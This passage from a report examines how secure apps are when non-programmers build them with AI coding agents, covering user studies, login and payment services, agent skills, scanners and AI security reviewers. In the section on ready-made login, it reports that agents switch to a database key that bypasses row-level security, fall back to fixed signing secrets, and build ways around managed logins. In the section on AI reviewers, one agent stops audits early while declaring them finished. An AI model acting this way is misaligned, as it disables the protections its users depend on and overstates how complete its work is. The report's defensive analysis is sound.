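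The study had no comparison group using an ordinary model or no model, so it can't show how many students would have made the same mistakes unaided. The second flaw also matters only if an outsider can influence the command, and the exercise may not have suggested that one could. Still, general suspicion of AI code rarely led students to check the code in front of them, even though 51 of them had already completed a security course.

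### Working code that nobody secured

Telling people that security counts is not always enough. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues hired 44 professional Java developers through a freelancing site and told them that their work would be assessed for both correctness and security. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to connect a desktop program to Google through OAuth to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. The "sign in with Google" button also uses OAuth, although this program needed access to data rather than a login.

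Only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the two who raised it deliberately told Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still contained all three flaws the researchers were looking for in the connection task.

With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers (91%) got the Google code to work, compared with 10 of 22 (45%) without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. Everyone completed the connection task, but Copilot users took about half as long. The researchers found no significant effect on security, and no solution in either group was fully secure.

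More than half of the unaided developers couldn't get the Google code working, so they had nothing to publish. Copilot helped developers get it working but didn't add the missing protections, so more insecure code became ready to use. Builders are an extreme case, since most of them would have no app without an agent.

"Fully secure" is a strict standard that hides differences between solutions. Every analysed Google solution, with or without AI, lacked the same three protections: the state value and PKCE, which protect the redirect back from Google, and a check that the program was really talking to Google. These shared omissions suggest a common source, perhaps the public example code that both people and models learn from.

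The connection task supports the same conclusion, since most developers had only the protection that came by default. Java's library checks a server's certificate, its proof of identity, unless the programmer turns this off, and only three of the 44 developers did so. The library didn't automatically check that the certificate belonged to the intended server, and none of the 44 added that check.

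### Understanding the code

A person who does think of security still has to understand the code to check it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) used 160 tasks to test how well 32 students in a first programming course understood functions that an AI had written to match plain-language descriptions. The students understood the code about a third of the time. Unlike the yoga teacher, they had begun to learn programming, and a single function is much easier to follow than a whole app.

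Experienced people also report trouble. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which developers generally reported understanding AI-written code less well than their own. Eight participants, most of them less experienced, said this was because the code didn't match what they had expected, for example because it used functions they didn't know. These findings are self-reported and not based on test scores. One participant said that human-written code was easier to follow, although the unfamiliar code in the experiment was also AI-written.

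Eleven of the same developers were happier to hand over tasks that were less critical, simpler or easy to verify, and seven asked for smaller pieces of code at a time. Neither habit helps a builder much, because she hands over everything, including the login page, and cannot read even ten lines of code.

In the survey *From Prompting to Verification*, 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code. The median rating was 4 among non-developers, 3 among novices and 2 among professionals. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again instead of looking for its cause.

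Even someone who understands all of the code may not notice a missing check. A student could explain every line of the yoga teacher's gift-code function without asking what happens when someone enters the same code twice, because no line deals with that case.

### Looking for a flaw

People do better when somebody tells them where to look. Yardim and colleagues asked the 41 developers whose first versions stored readable passwords to store them securely, and 35 sent a new version. According to the paper's list of submissions, 23 of the 41 ended up with a slow hashing function. The others used a fast one, used an encoding that anyone can reverse, or changed nothing. In the group that had received no extra instruction, the average security score rose from 1.3 to 5.2 out of 7. But the request named both the part of the app and the problem, and the yoga teacher would get such a hint only after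 somebody else had found the flaw.

A general request for secure code had much less effect. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave 159 freelance developers a small website to complete, with registration, login, and pages for saving and deleting links, and asked them all to pay attention to security. A third used the paid version of Google's Gemini, a third the free version, and a third no AI. The researchers checked the 138 working submissions for five kinds of flaw and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided.

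| Share of working submissions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of user input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant, but the difference for the paid version came close to the usual threshold, so a larger study might find that it helps. Gemini users did better on password storage and SQL injection, which have standard solutions, but no better on request forgery, which nearly everybody missed. Singh and colleagues found a similar split in code that agents wrote alone.

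Programming experience improved scores modestly. Jost and colleagues report in their text that one standard deviation more experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43, but their table gives 1.23. Security experience didn't help. Developers who reported some averaged 1.95 and those without averaged 2.20, a difference that could be due to chance.

The most direct evidence about people who can't program comes from outside web security. *From Prompting to Verification* cites a 2025 case study by Virk and Liu in which business users analysing data with AI-written code often missed errors in the code, even when the researchers had explicitly warned them. A missing ownership check can be harder to notice than an error in a sales analysis, because every page still looks right, while the sales error might produce an odd number.

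A builder can also ask the AI to review the code. Mousavi and colleagues tested this on 38 of their developers' saved conversations by adding a final message that asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practice. They then compared the code before and after.

| Flaw | What Copilot did after the review prompt |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified encryption version | Fixed 13 of 14 cases |
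| Accepting any server's certificate | Fixed the only case |
| Not checking that the certificate belongs to the intended server | Fixed 42%, and gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest |
| Google credentials stored in readable form | Gave advice, but the secrets stayed in the code or in a file |
| Missing state value, PKCE or check on Google's identity | Never mentioned them |

For the Google task, the review contained sensible advice about passwords and tokens but nothing about the three protections missing from every solution. Someone who didn't already know about those protections would have no reason to think the review was incomplete.

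One of the two developers who raised security had asked Copilot for a review during the experiment, after the Google code worked. Copilot recommended encrypted storage, among other things, but the developer ended the task without adding it.

### Judging one's own work

After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked developers whether they agreed that their solution was secure. The developers disagreed in only 11 of 88 answers, eight about work done without AI and three about work done with Copilot. On the Google task, 77% of Copilot users agreed or strongly agreed that their solution was secure, compared with 64% of those working without AI. Overconfidence was common in both groups, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

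Yardim and colleagues assigned the security instruction at random, so the developers who didn't receive it provide a check on what the others said they would have done. Of the 40 developers who received the instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. Six of the 40 who didn't receive it hashed the passwords in their first version. The two groups had similar backgrounds, so most of the 31 were probably wrong.

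Six developers declined to send a second version even after the researchers asked for secure storage, and their explanations were mostly confident. Three believed they had encrypted the passwords, but they had only encoded them in Base64. One thought the database had already encrypted them. Developers across the whole sample rated their own knowledge of password storage fairly high, at an average of 5.3 out of 7.

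Perry and colleagues' *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, first released in 2022, is the best-known early study of overconfidence. Its 47 participants, a mix of students and professionals, worked on security-related tasks in three programming languages. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who were sceptical of the assistant and worded their prompts precisely produced fewer flaws. The newer experiments with Copilot and Gemini did not find that AI made code less secure, but the mismatch between confidence and results has persisted.

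Some people take working code as proof that it is secure. When Park and colleagues asked students why they trusted the security of AI-written code, two answered that the code worked. Few students said this so directly, but the yoga teacher would have little other evidence to judge by.

After Park and colleagues sent the students a report on the planted flaws, 21 of them answered the trust question again. The share who expressed distrust rose from 48% to 71%. Nobody tested whether those students then wrote safer code. There is reason to doubt it, because in the earlier result distrustful students accepted the flaw nine times out of ten.

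### What follows for people who can't program

None of these experiments tested whether people who can't program notice a login or payment flaw. It is safe to assume that the yoga teacher would do worse than the programmers at reading code, though not necessarily at everything. She can't notice a missing line in a language she doesn't know, and practice seems to matter. *From Prompting to Verification* found that the amount of coding people did without AI predicted how often they checked AI-written code. After accounting for practice, it found no detectable difference between people who called themselves non-developers and those who called themselves professionals.

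Programming expertise may matter less for thinking of security in the first place. "Can one member read another's injury notes?" is a question about running a yoga studio, and a teacher used to keeping her students' health problems private might ask it sooner than a programmer doing a paid exercise. Formal knowledge was a poor predictor in several of these studies: most of Park and colleagues' students had taken a security course, and Jost and colleagues' developers with security experience scored no higher than the rest. But builders who don't know that payment notices can be forged won't worry about forgery.

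Builders who know they can't assess the code might be more cautious than professionals who think they can, or they might accept a working page as proof that the code is sound. *From Prompting to Verification* found that non-developers and professionals gave similar ratings of how fragile and error-prone AI-written code is, which suggests that builders aren't naive about quality in general. Its questions didn't mention security, however, and its researchers knew of no study that had directly measured how the gap between confidence and quality changes with experience. Fewer than a third of the non-developers surveyed made web or mobile apps, so the group differs from people who publish an online shop.

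The programmers in these experiments may have been less careful than they would be at work because little was at stake. One engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study was satisfied with the AI's output but said he wouldn't be in his actual job, and two of Yardim and colleagues' students said they would have secured the passwords at a company. But in an earlier experiment that Yardim and colleagues cite, developers who believed they were doing real company work stored passwords no more carefully than those who knew they were in a study.

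All these experiments used models older than today's, and most gave people an assistant rather than an agent that builds the whole app. Newer agents leave fewer flaws, but that doesn't make people better at noticing the ones that remain. Those flaws may be harder to notice, since a mostly correct app gives less cause for suspicion.

### Checks that need no code reading

The yoga teacher can test some of the app's access rules by trying to break them. She needs two test accounts, one paid and one unpaid, and a private browser window, which starts without her login cookie, so the app treats her as a logged-out visitor. She should use Stripe's test mode for the payment checks.

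| What she does | Sign of a flaw | What a good result doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the address of one member's profile and opens it while logged in as another member | The profile appears | Loose checks on saving, deleting or exporting, which often don't show in the address bar |
| Opens a class's address in the private window | The class plays | A video file with its own unprotected address |
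| Opens the "thank you" page from the unpaid account | The account becomes a member | Forged payment notices |
| Enters 20 wrong passwords, then the right one | The app never slows her down or blocks her | Guesses spread over many accounts |
| Uses the same password reset link twice | It works the second time | A link that can change someone else's password |
| Redeems a gift code twice | She gets a second free month | Programs that guess codes |
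| Refunds a test payment, then opens a class | The class still plays | Mishandled renewals and disputed charges |

A bad result usually means that something needs fixing. The password test can be an exception, because an app that blocks her after 50 wrong guesses is within the NIST limit but would look unprotected if she stopped at 20. A good result is weaker evidence because each test tries only one route. The profile test, for instance, covers only one kind of page, so she should repeat it for invoices, bookings and anything else that belongs to one person.

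Some flaws that sound technical leave signs a builder can see. She can find a leaked Stripe key by searching the page for "sk_live". If the "forgotten password" email contains her old password, the app has stored it in a form that somebody can read. When she presses "sign in with Google", the address of the Google page that opens normally contains "state=" and "code_challenge=" if the app uses those protections. Some versions of the button work differently, so if these are missing, she has a reason to ask the agent why, but not proof of a flaw. Finding them doesn't show that the server checks the values when the browser returns to the app.

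Comparing the app's active members with Stripe's paid subscriptions is the only check here that can reveal cheating by people she has never met.

Other flaws are harder for her to check. She can't see whether the app hashes passwords with a slow function, and she has no easy way to send the forged message that would test the webhook signature. She would also have to repeat the checks after every change that touches accounts or payments, as Wiz's researchers did after each repair at Moltbook.

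The evidence on whether builders do any of this is thin. *From Prompting to Verification* asked people whether they test AI-written code carefully, and the median answer was "agree" in all three groups, including non-developers. It didn't ask how they test. The median answer was also "agree" when people were asked whether they usually run the code once to see if it works, so that may be the only test many of them do. The maker of a subscription app discovered the endlessly repeatable free trial by coming back as a former customer. That kind of check works, but this is one case.

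Deng and colleagues' audit provides indirect evidence of what builders notice. Most of the live apps had broken access control, which their owners had apparently either not looked for or not found. Some of those flaws could be found only by writing a request by hand or reading the source code, but testing with a second account would probably have revealed others.

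## Using ready-made login and payment services

A developer who can't check login and payment code can have her agent write less of it by using ready-made parts. Many are available from specialist companies and open-source projects, which employ or attract people who look for security flaws full-time. But these parts cover only some of the system, and the agent still has to get the rest right.

### How the login work divides

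The yoga teacher's agent can build the login in three ways. It can write all the code itself. It can install an open-source login library, such as Better Auth or NextAuth, which runs inside her app and stores the members' accounts in her own database. Or it can connect the app to managed authentication, a login service that a company such as Clerk or Auth0 runs on its own computers. With managed authentication, Dana types her password into the provider's form, and the provider gives her browser a signed token. On each request, the app's server checks the signature and reads Dana's user ID from the token.

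Libraries and services differ in their defaults, so the table shows the typical division.

| Job | Written from scratch | Login library | Managed authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password storage | App | Library | Provider |
| Limits on guessing | App | Library, sometimes only if switched on | Provider |
| Session expiry and logout | App | Library, using the app's settings | Provider, using the app's settings |
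| Password reset | App | Library, but the app sends the email | Provider |
| Checks for "sign in with Google" | App | Library | Provider |
| Requiring a login on each private page | App | App | App |
| Ownership checks | App | App | App |
| Keeping secret keys out of the browser | App | App | App |
| Installing security fixes | App | App | Provider, except for the connecting code in the app |

No login product can do the ownership check by itself, because it can identify Dana but has no record that injury notes are private and class descriptions are public. Even the simpler check, that somebody is logged in, runs only where the agent's code calls it. If the agent leaves out that call for one address, strangers can open that address, however good the provider is.

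Professional software shows the same split. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, inspected 2.1 million lines of code in nine established Java systems and marked every line that belonged to a security feature, which came to 183,395 lines, or about 9%. Projects often took standard parts such as encryption from outside, but they wrote most of their access control and session management themselves. The outside libraries also needed a lot of connecting code. These are big server programs such as Hadoop, so the 9% is a poor guide to a booking site.

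A ready-made login also brings new keys to protect. Each Supabase project has a public key and a "service_role" key, which bypasses row-level security. OpenSourceMalware's *Security Anti-Patterns Caused by AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes agents that hit an access error, switch to the service_role key, and leave it in code that the browser downloads. Anyone who finds the key there can read the whole database.

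A login library usually has a signing secret instead. According to OpenSourceMalware, agents often write code that uses a fixed word such as "secret" if nobody has set a signing secret. The app then works on its first run, but anyone who guesses the word can sign a token in Dana's name. These are a security team's observations and don't include counts.

### How the payment work divides

Stripe refuses raw card numbers from most accounts, so an agent will usually choose between two ready-made forms rather than write card handling from scratch. An embedded card form sits on the app's page, inside a frame that Stripe serves and that the page's code can't read. Hosted checkout, which the yoga app uses, puts the whole form on Stripe's site and reduces what the card industry's rules require of the app owner.

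| Job | Embedded card form | Hosted checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the card number | Stripe | Stripe |
| Other payment methods, bank approval, card errors | Stripe and the app | Stripe |
| Choosing the right price | App | App |
| Tying the payment to Dana's account | App | App |
| Keeping the secret key out of the browser | App | App |
| Verifying webhooks and ignoring duplicates | App | App |
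| Updating the entitlement | App | App |

Hosted checkout means the agent writes a fair amount less code for the payment page, but it doesn't prevent any of the flaws that cost the yoga teacher $730 in one month. Stripe's *Reading the signals*, by an adviser who reviews large customers' integrations, describes a similar gap in AI-built payment code. The form appears, the payment runs from end to end and the demonstration passes, but the code may still not handle the money as intended.

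OpenSourceMalware reports that agents consistently skip the webhook signature check, because it needs an extra secret and the original text of the message. Agents did better in Ong and Vikati's test. None of the failures on the FastAPI framework involved webhooks, and signature checks went wrong only in some of the Next.js runs. But Ong and Vikati's prompt instructed the agents to verify the signature with a named method and reject unsigned requests, and the yoga teacher's description wouldn't include any of those instructions.

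### What agents choose when nobody says

A builder who asks for "login" rarely names a product, so the agent picks one. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's agent 2,430 open-ended prompts, such as "add user authentication", that named no tool, in four starter projects. Of the 109 login answers with a clear choice, 48% were custom code. The agent used NextAuth 91% of the time in Next.js projects and wrote its own login every time in the Python project.

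Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the prompts with Claude Fable 5, which wrote its own login in 28 of 44 answers (64%), compared with 42% to 52% for earlier models. With samples this small, the increase could be partly chance, but the overall share of custom code across all 20 kinds of tool also rose, from 11% of choices with Sonnet 4.5 to 21% with Fable 5. Amplifying advises developers that a small home-made version is fine for a cache (a temporary store that speeds up an app) but "worth a second look for auth".

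In one answer, Fable said it had written its own login because Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". This explains part of the preference, since an agent can finish a home-made login without stopping but has to wait for a person to sign up for a managed service.

Nine of the 44 answers, all from a starter project with no server of its own, kept the login's data in the browser's local storage. Users can edit anything in their own browser, so this login can't protect data from them. But it looks like any other login page, and a builder could add private records behind it. The agent often named a proper service to replace it later, but that note only helps a builder who reads and understands it.

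Agents choose payment services more consistently than login services. Fable chose Stripe in all 21 of its payment answers, and the earlier models chose it in 64 of 70. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) summarises a larger test by the marketing company Armature, which covered 5,292 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some prompts imitated vibe coders, who describe a symptom instead of naming a feature. Nine times in ten, the agents chose Stripe for payments. They never chose PayPal, though it came up in 139 sessions. Across all kinds of feature, Claude Code built its own version in 19% of sessions and the other two agents in about 10%. Armature sells help with getting products picked by agents, so it benefits if people think these choices matter.

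An agent that uses Stripe still has to choose between its interfaces. The older one, PaymentIntents, requires the app to calculate an amount and ask Stripe to charge it. With the newer Checkout Sessions, the app lists what the customer is buying, and Stripe handles the pricing, tax and payment steps. Michelle Bu says in *Advancing developer craft*, a talk by two Stripe product leads, that agents consistently recommend PaymentIntents, which she calls unnecessarily complex, though she gives no percentage. She blames outdated training data, such as old documentation and five-year-old forum threads.

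For example, Bu asked Claude Code to add subscriptions to a made-up business, and it suggested an interface that Stripe had deprecated in 2019. It then wrote a form that accepted only cards, although many of her customers were in Europe, where people often pay by other methods. She had not yet supplied a key, so the form appeared as an empty rectangle and she couldn't test it. These aren't security flaws in themselves, but each extra piece of payment code is more code that an agent can get wrong and a builder can't check.

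Builders on Lovable or Replit may face these choices less often, because the platform makes them. OpenSourceMalware lists Supabase's login service as the default on Lovable, Replit's own service as the default on Replit, and a built-in login for Base44. Managed authentication is therefore probably common among people who can't program, while Claude Code, a tool for programmers, more often writes its own.

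### Instructions that providers write for agents

Providers have started to write instructions for agents as well as people. An agent skill is a file of guidance that an agent can load when a task calls for it. An MCP server gives the agent a fixed set of tools for tasks such as searching the provider's documentation or creating a subscription plan. Stripe packages both in a plugin that updates itself. OpenAI's *stripe-best-practices*, a copy of Stripe's skill, directs agents to Checkout Sessions for both one-time payments and custom forms.

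With these tools installed, Bu's colleague Nilofer Rajpurkar repeated the same prompt. The agent asked where the customers lived, recommended hosted checkout and set up a test account without needing a key first. This was a staged demonstration by the company that makes the tools. In tests by Tessl, a company that rates agent skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.35 times as high with Stripe's skill as without it, but the tests covered only three scenarios.

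Supabase has published more evidence. It released its skills in April 2026 after seeing agents leave out row-level security and invent commands that don't exist, as Supabase (2026) explains. Daniel Vaughan (2026) gives the results for the building stage of its benchmark:

| Model | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78% | 89% |

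Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored 100% without help. The percentages are consistent with a set of nine tasks, which would make each improvement only one or two tasks. The gain for weaker models agrees with Paddle's payment benchmark, where short guides helped the cheaper models most.

An agent can also ignore the guidance. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, tested agents on new Next.js features that were missing from their training data. According to The Decoder, the agents did not open the skill in 56% of cases, and their pass rate was 53% with or without it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that explicitly telling the agents to use the skill raised the rate to 79%. Putting a short index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file that the agent always reads, raised it to 100%.

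Next.js (2026) has included such a file in every new project since March, so a builder benefits without knowing it exists. Vercel's tasks measured whether agents used new features correctly, not whether the code was secure. The results still suggest that guidance for builders has to arrive automatically, because a person who doesn't know about row-level security won't install a skill about it.

The provider's own guidance can also be wrong. Limonczenko and Richers (2026) had agents follow Supabase's guide to row-level security and found that the agents granted risky default access to the database. They rewrote the guide until the test passed. They argue that a human reader might have noticed the problem, but an agent keeps following the guide. Corrections to a guide also reach every agent that reads it afterwards, but agents don't always read the documentation. Supabase found that Claude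 Code opened its documentation in under 40% of test scenarios, even with skills loaded.

### Whether ready-made parts make apps safer

No published study appears to have built the same app with and without a managed login and then attacked both. The closest is Ong and Vikati's experiment, in which both agents did much better on FastAPI than on Next.js. About half of that gap came from six tests that FastAPI's built-in parts pass automatically. Those parts check the form of incoming data, handle uploaded files and decide which other websites may send requests.

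The other half came from code the agents had to write themselves on Next.js, where results varied from run to run. Claude Code scored between 60% and 92% on the same task, and in two of three runs its upload page accepted program files that the prompt told it to reject. This is good evidence that a built-in protection is more reliable than one the agent writes, but weaker evidence about login services, which the experiment didn't include.

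Their comparison of login tokens is harder to interpret. In two of its six runs, Codex wrote the code that signs and checks tokens by hand instead of using a library. One handwritten version compared signatures in a way that could in theory leak the correct one through tiny timing differences, and it didn't check which signing method a token claimed to use. Yet that run scored 92%, the same as the two Codex runs on the same framework that used a library. The tests didn't cover such subtle flaws, so scores like these may not reflect a library's main advantage.

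A library doesn't guarantee safe settings either. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) asked several models the same question about setting up "sign in with Google"-style login with Spring Security, a long-established Java library. Every model produced a working set-up, but the security settings differed. The more complete answers were also more likely to contain a placeholder where the secret should go. Similarly, none of the Google sign-in solutions from Mousavi and colleagues' developers included all the protections, with or without AI.

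The audit of live apps by Deng and colleagues offers indirect evidence. Lovable apps usually come with Supabase's managed login and Claude Code apps use a mixture, but the two groups had similarly high rates of flaws. The audit could have missed a benefit from managed login, because it didn't sort the apps by type of login and the groups differ in other ways. Of the 176 authentication failures it found, 79 were in browser code, where a provider's server can do little. An agent can also build a way around a managed login, as one did with the fixed username and password.

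These results suggest that a vetted component does its default jobs reliably. It does optional jobs only if the agent turns them on, and the app must still check who owns the data and what each user is entitled to. Broken access control is the most common flaw in the audit, so even a perfect login service would leave most of the apps with a problem.

### Flaws in the components and how the fixes arrive

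Widely used components can also have serious flaws. In March 2025, the maintainers of Next.js disclosed CVE-2025-29927, a flaw rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. Many Next.js apps check logins in "middleware", code that runs before the server handles a page. Next.js added a special header to some of its own internal requests so that they wouldn't pass through the middleware repeatedly. The server didn't check where the header came from, so anyone who added it to a request could skip the middleware and its login check. Apps that checked the session again when accessing data were still protected.

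Better Auth had a flaw similar to the missing ownership check in agent-written code. One of its optional features lets users create keys that programs can use in place of a login. If a request came without a session but included a user's ID, the library treated it as coming from that user. A stranger who knew the ID could create a key to that user's account. The flaw affected only apps that used the optional feature. The maintainers fixed it, as CVE-2025-61928, in version 1.3.26 in the autumn of 2025.

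A fix in a library reaches the yoga app in three steps. The maintainers release a new version, somebody changes the version that the app uses, and somebody publishes the app again. The teacher may not know that her app contains Better Auth, so she may have no reason to update it. Most of the apps in Deng and colleagues' collection were built in a short burst of work, so many owners may never come back to update them. Deng and colleagues also list updating vulnerable components among the jobs that agents leave to the user.

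With managed authentication, the provider fixes its own servers for every customer at once, and only the connecting code inside the app still needs an update. A hosting company can sometimes help too. Vercel protected the Next.js apps on its platform from the middleware flaw, while people who ran Next.js elsewhere had to update it or block the header.

Installing every update immediately is also risky. Ong and Vikati describe an attack on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests with about 83 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the lead maintainer's account and published two versions containing remote-control malware. A security company noticed within six minutes, but an app that installed the newest version in that time would have installed the malware too. Neither agent in their test set fixed versions for the libraries it installed.

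*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) notes that adding one library to an app can pull in dozens of other packages, along with any known flaws they contain. In the paper's 400 generated apps, the added exposure came from the choice of libraries. OpenSourceMalware reports that agents also install outdated versions or try to install packages that don't exist. Attackers register the invented names and wait for an agent to request them.

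### Cost, lock-in and shared failures

Cost is a minor objection for a small site. The big managed login services have free plans that would cover the yoga teacher's 100 members, and Stripe charges the same card fee whether she uses its hosted page or an embedded form. Cost matters more if the site attracts tens of thousands of users.

Leaving a provider can be harder. Some login services don't release password hashes, or do so only on request, and without them every member has to choose a new password. A login library avoids this because members' accounts stay in the teacher's own database, which is one of the reasons Fable gave for choosing Better Auth. Lock-in is strongest when one platform supplies everything. OpenSourceMalware notes that Base44 runs the database, login and email, and that customers on its free plan can't export their code.

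When many apps rely on one company, a failure there can affect all of them. On 20 April 2026, Vercel disclosed a break-in. An employee had given an outside AI tool full access to a company Google account. Attackers compromised the tool's maker and got from there into Vercel's systems. According to OpenSourceMalware, thousands of customers had to replace the keys they had stored with Vercel. For the yoga teacher, that could mean understanding the warning email, finding her Stripe key, creating a new one, putting it in the app and cancelling the old one.

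Lovable's authorization flaw came to light the same week. It exposed other customers' source code and chats, including some chats into which customers had pasted keys. A change in February had caused the flaw. Researchers began reporting it on 22 February, but the people handling the reports closed them because Lovable's documentation wrongly described the access as intended. Lovable fixed the flaw on 20 April, after it became public.

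A developer who avoids these companies has to do their work herself. An attack on Vercel or Clerk may affect thousands of apps at once, but those companies have staff who can detect a break-in, repair it and tell customers what to do. The 182 insecure apps in Deng and colleagues' study were vulnerable without a break-in at a shared provider, and their owners had nobody to warn them. For someone who can't read code, hosted checkout is therefore an easy choice and managed authentication is usually the better option, provided the agent connects them correctly.

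## Automated scanners and AI reviewers

A builder can use other software to check the code the agent still has to write. How much this helps depends on what the software examines.

### One flawed route

Suppose the yoga teacher asks for a button that downloads a member's injury note as a PDF, and the agent writes this:

```
stripe_key = "sk_live_..."
use package pdf_maker, version 2.0

on request "download injury note N":
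    user = find_session(cookie)
    if there is no user: refuse
    note = run database command
           "select * from injury_notes where id = " + N
    send pdf_maker(note)
```

The code contains a live Stripe key, an old package with a publicly known flaw, a database command built from whatever the visitor sends as N, and no ownership check.

A secret scanner searches the project's text for strings that look like credentials. A simple pattern finds the "sk_live" at the start of this key. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a scanner that has such patterns for Stripe keys, Amazon keys and other common formats, and skips obvious placeholders. Xie warns that it will miss disguised keys, which would include the letter-shifted OpenAI key in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

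A static scanner such as CodeQL or Semgrep treats a value from the browser as untrusted. It follows the value through the code and reports SQL injection if it finds that the value reaches a database command without being made safe. The same rule works for every app, since visitors should never be able to write database commands.

A dependency scanner compares the app's packages and their versions with public lists of known flaws. It reports pdf_maker 2.0 because that version has a listed flaw, but it doesn't examine the code the agent wrote.

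The agent then moves the key into the server's settings, updates the package and separates the database command from the data. All three scanners now pass the route:

```
on request "download injury note N":
    user = find_session(cookie)
    if there is no user: refuse
    note = fetch injury note N safely
    send pdf_maker(note)
```

Any member can still download anyone's note by changing N, because the code doesn't specify whose note it is or who may read it. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a route that returns an invoice to any logged-in user. That code would be correct in an app where invoices are shared documents, so a rule written in advance can't determine whether it is a flaw. A static scanner can look for a standard guard, such as a login check, but the download route has one. If the scanner warned about every record that an app fetches by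 number, it would also warn about the class timetable. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), web apps seldom explicitly specify who may access what, so a scanner usually has nothing to compare the code with.

A live test can expose the flaw without anyone reading the code. The testing program logs in as Dana, requests another member's note and checks whether it arrives. The test covers only the requests the program tries, and someone or something still has to decide that injury notes are private and the timetable isn't.

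An AI reviewer, a language model or agent told to look for security flaws, can infer that rule. The table is called "injury_notes", each record has an owner, and the route that displays a note on screen compares the owner with the logged-in user, so the download route probably should too. The inference can be wrong if, for example, the teacher wants substitute instructors to download notes.

### Detection and false alarms

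Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, collected 69 server routes from open-source projects, each in two versions, one with an access-control flaw that has since become public and one with the developers' repair. A good tool flags only the flawed version. The percentages below are averages over 35 projects.

| Tool | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the repaired version |
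|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (static scanner) | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep (static scanner) | 17% | 16% |
| A language model shown the relevant code | 47% | 11% |
| FLINT, the researchers' own tool | 85% | 27% |
| Claude Code | 92% | 12% |
| Codex | 97% | 23% |

None of the CodeQL queries that the researchers could run on these projects covers record ownership. Semgrep's warnings appeared almost as often on repaired code as on flawed code, so they were of little use for detecting the flaw. Static scanners also give different results for the kinds of flaw they are built to find. *SecDrift* (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on the same AI-written programs. Bandit flagged 515, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. The paper notes that a flag doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the code.

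The two agents did far better, although the researchers ran both on a DeepSeek model instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models. Claude Code took a median of 167 seconds per route and cost 0.19 yuan. Reviewing an app's 40 routes one after another would take just under two hours and cost about a dollar. If all 40 routes were sound and the table's rates applied, Claude Code would raise about five false alarms and Codex about nine.

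The agents sometimes flagged the right route for the wrong reason. On 41 flaws that the researchers had discovered themselves, Claude Code flagged 34 of the routes but pointed to within five lines of the faulty access in only 21. Codex flagged 40 and located 23. A repair based on a report that missed the faulty access could easily change the wrong code.

An authorization check can look correct but protect nothing. In one business-reporting platform, any user could delete another user's access token, a credential that lets programs use the account. The code checked whether the caller was allowed to delete the token, but it treated the caller as the token's owner instead of looking up the real owner, so everyone passed. A language model shown only the relevant code reported no flaw, and when asked whether the deletion was restricted, it cited the useless check. Claude Code and Codex, which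 could search the whole project, both found the flaw.

In these tests the agent knew which route to examine, but a builder usually doesn't. Duarte and colleagues gave an agent whole projects containing a total of 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws. The agent found three. It could have taken 200 turns on each project but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it declared the audit finished. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the flaws, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings.

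The researchers then had the same model list every route and work through them one at a time. It wrote down what each route's code should guarantee and tried to describe a request that would break the guarantee. It found 19 of the 30 flaws this way. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed 51% of the method's reports, including flaws outside the 30.

The experiment used MiniMax M2.5, which is weak by current standards, so agents in today's products would probably find more than three flaws without such direction. The projects were also large, with a median of 220 routes, far more than the yoga app has. But an agent that stops early leaves no record of the routes it skipped, and a builder who types "check my app's security" gives it no such direction.

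Results also vary between runs. Duarte and colleagues repeated the route-by-route review five times on each of the eight smallest cases. The review found four of the flaws every time, missed two every time and found the other two only in some runs. Repeating a review is therefore worthwhile, but it won't reveal a flaw the model consistently misses.

### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 flaws

Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 live apps shows that findings from AI reviews need a lot of sorting. Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) and GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex) each reviewed every app twice, with different security instructions each time.

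| Stage | Reports left | Average per app |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI reviews of each app | 11,150 | 56 |
| After merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 | 11 |
| After an agent tried to confirm each report | 1,287 | 6.4 |
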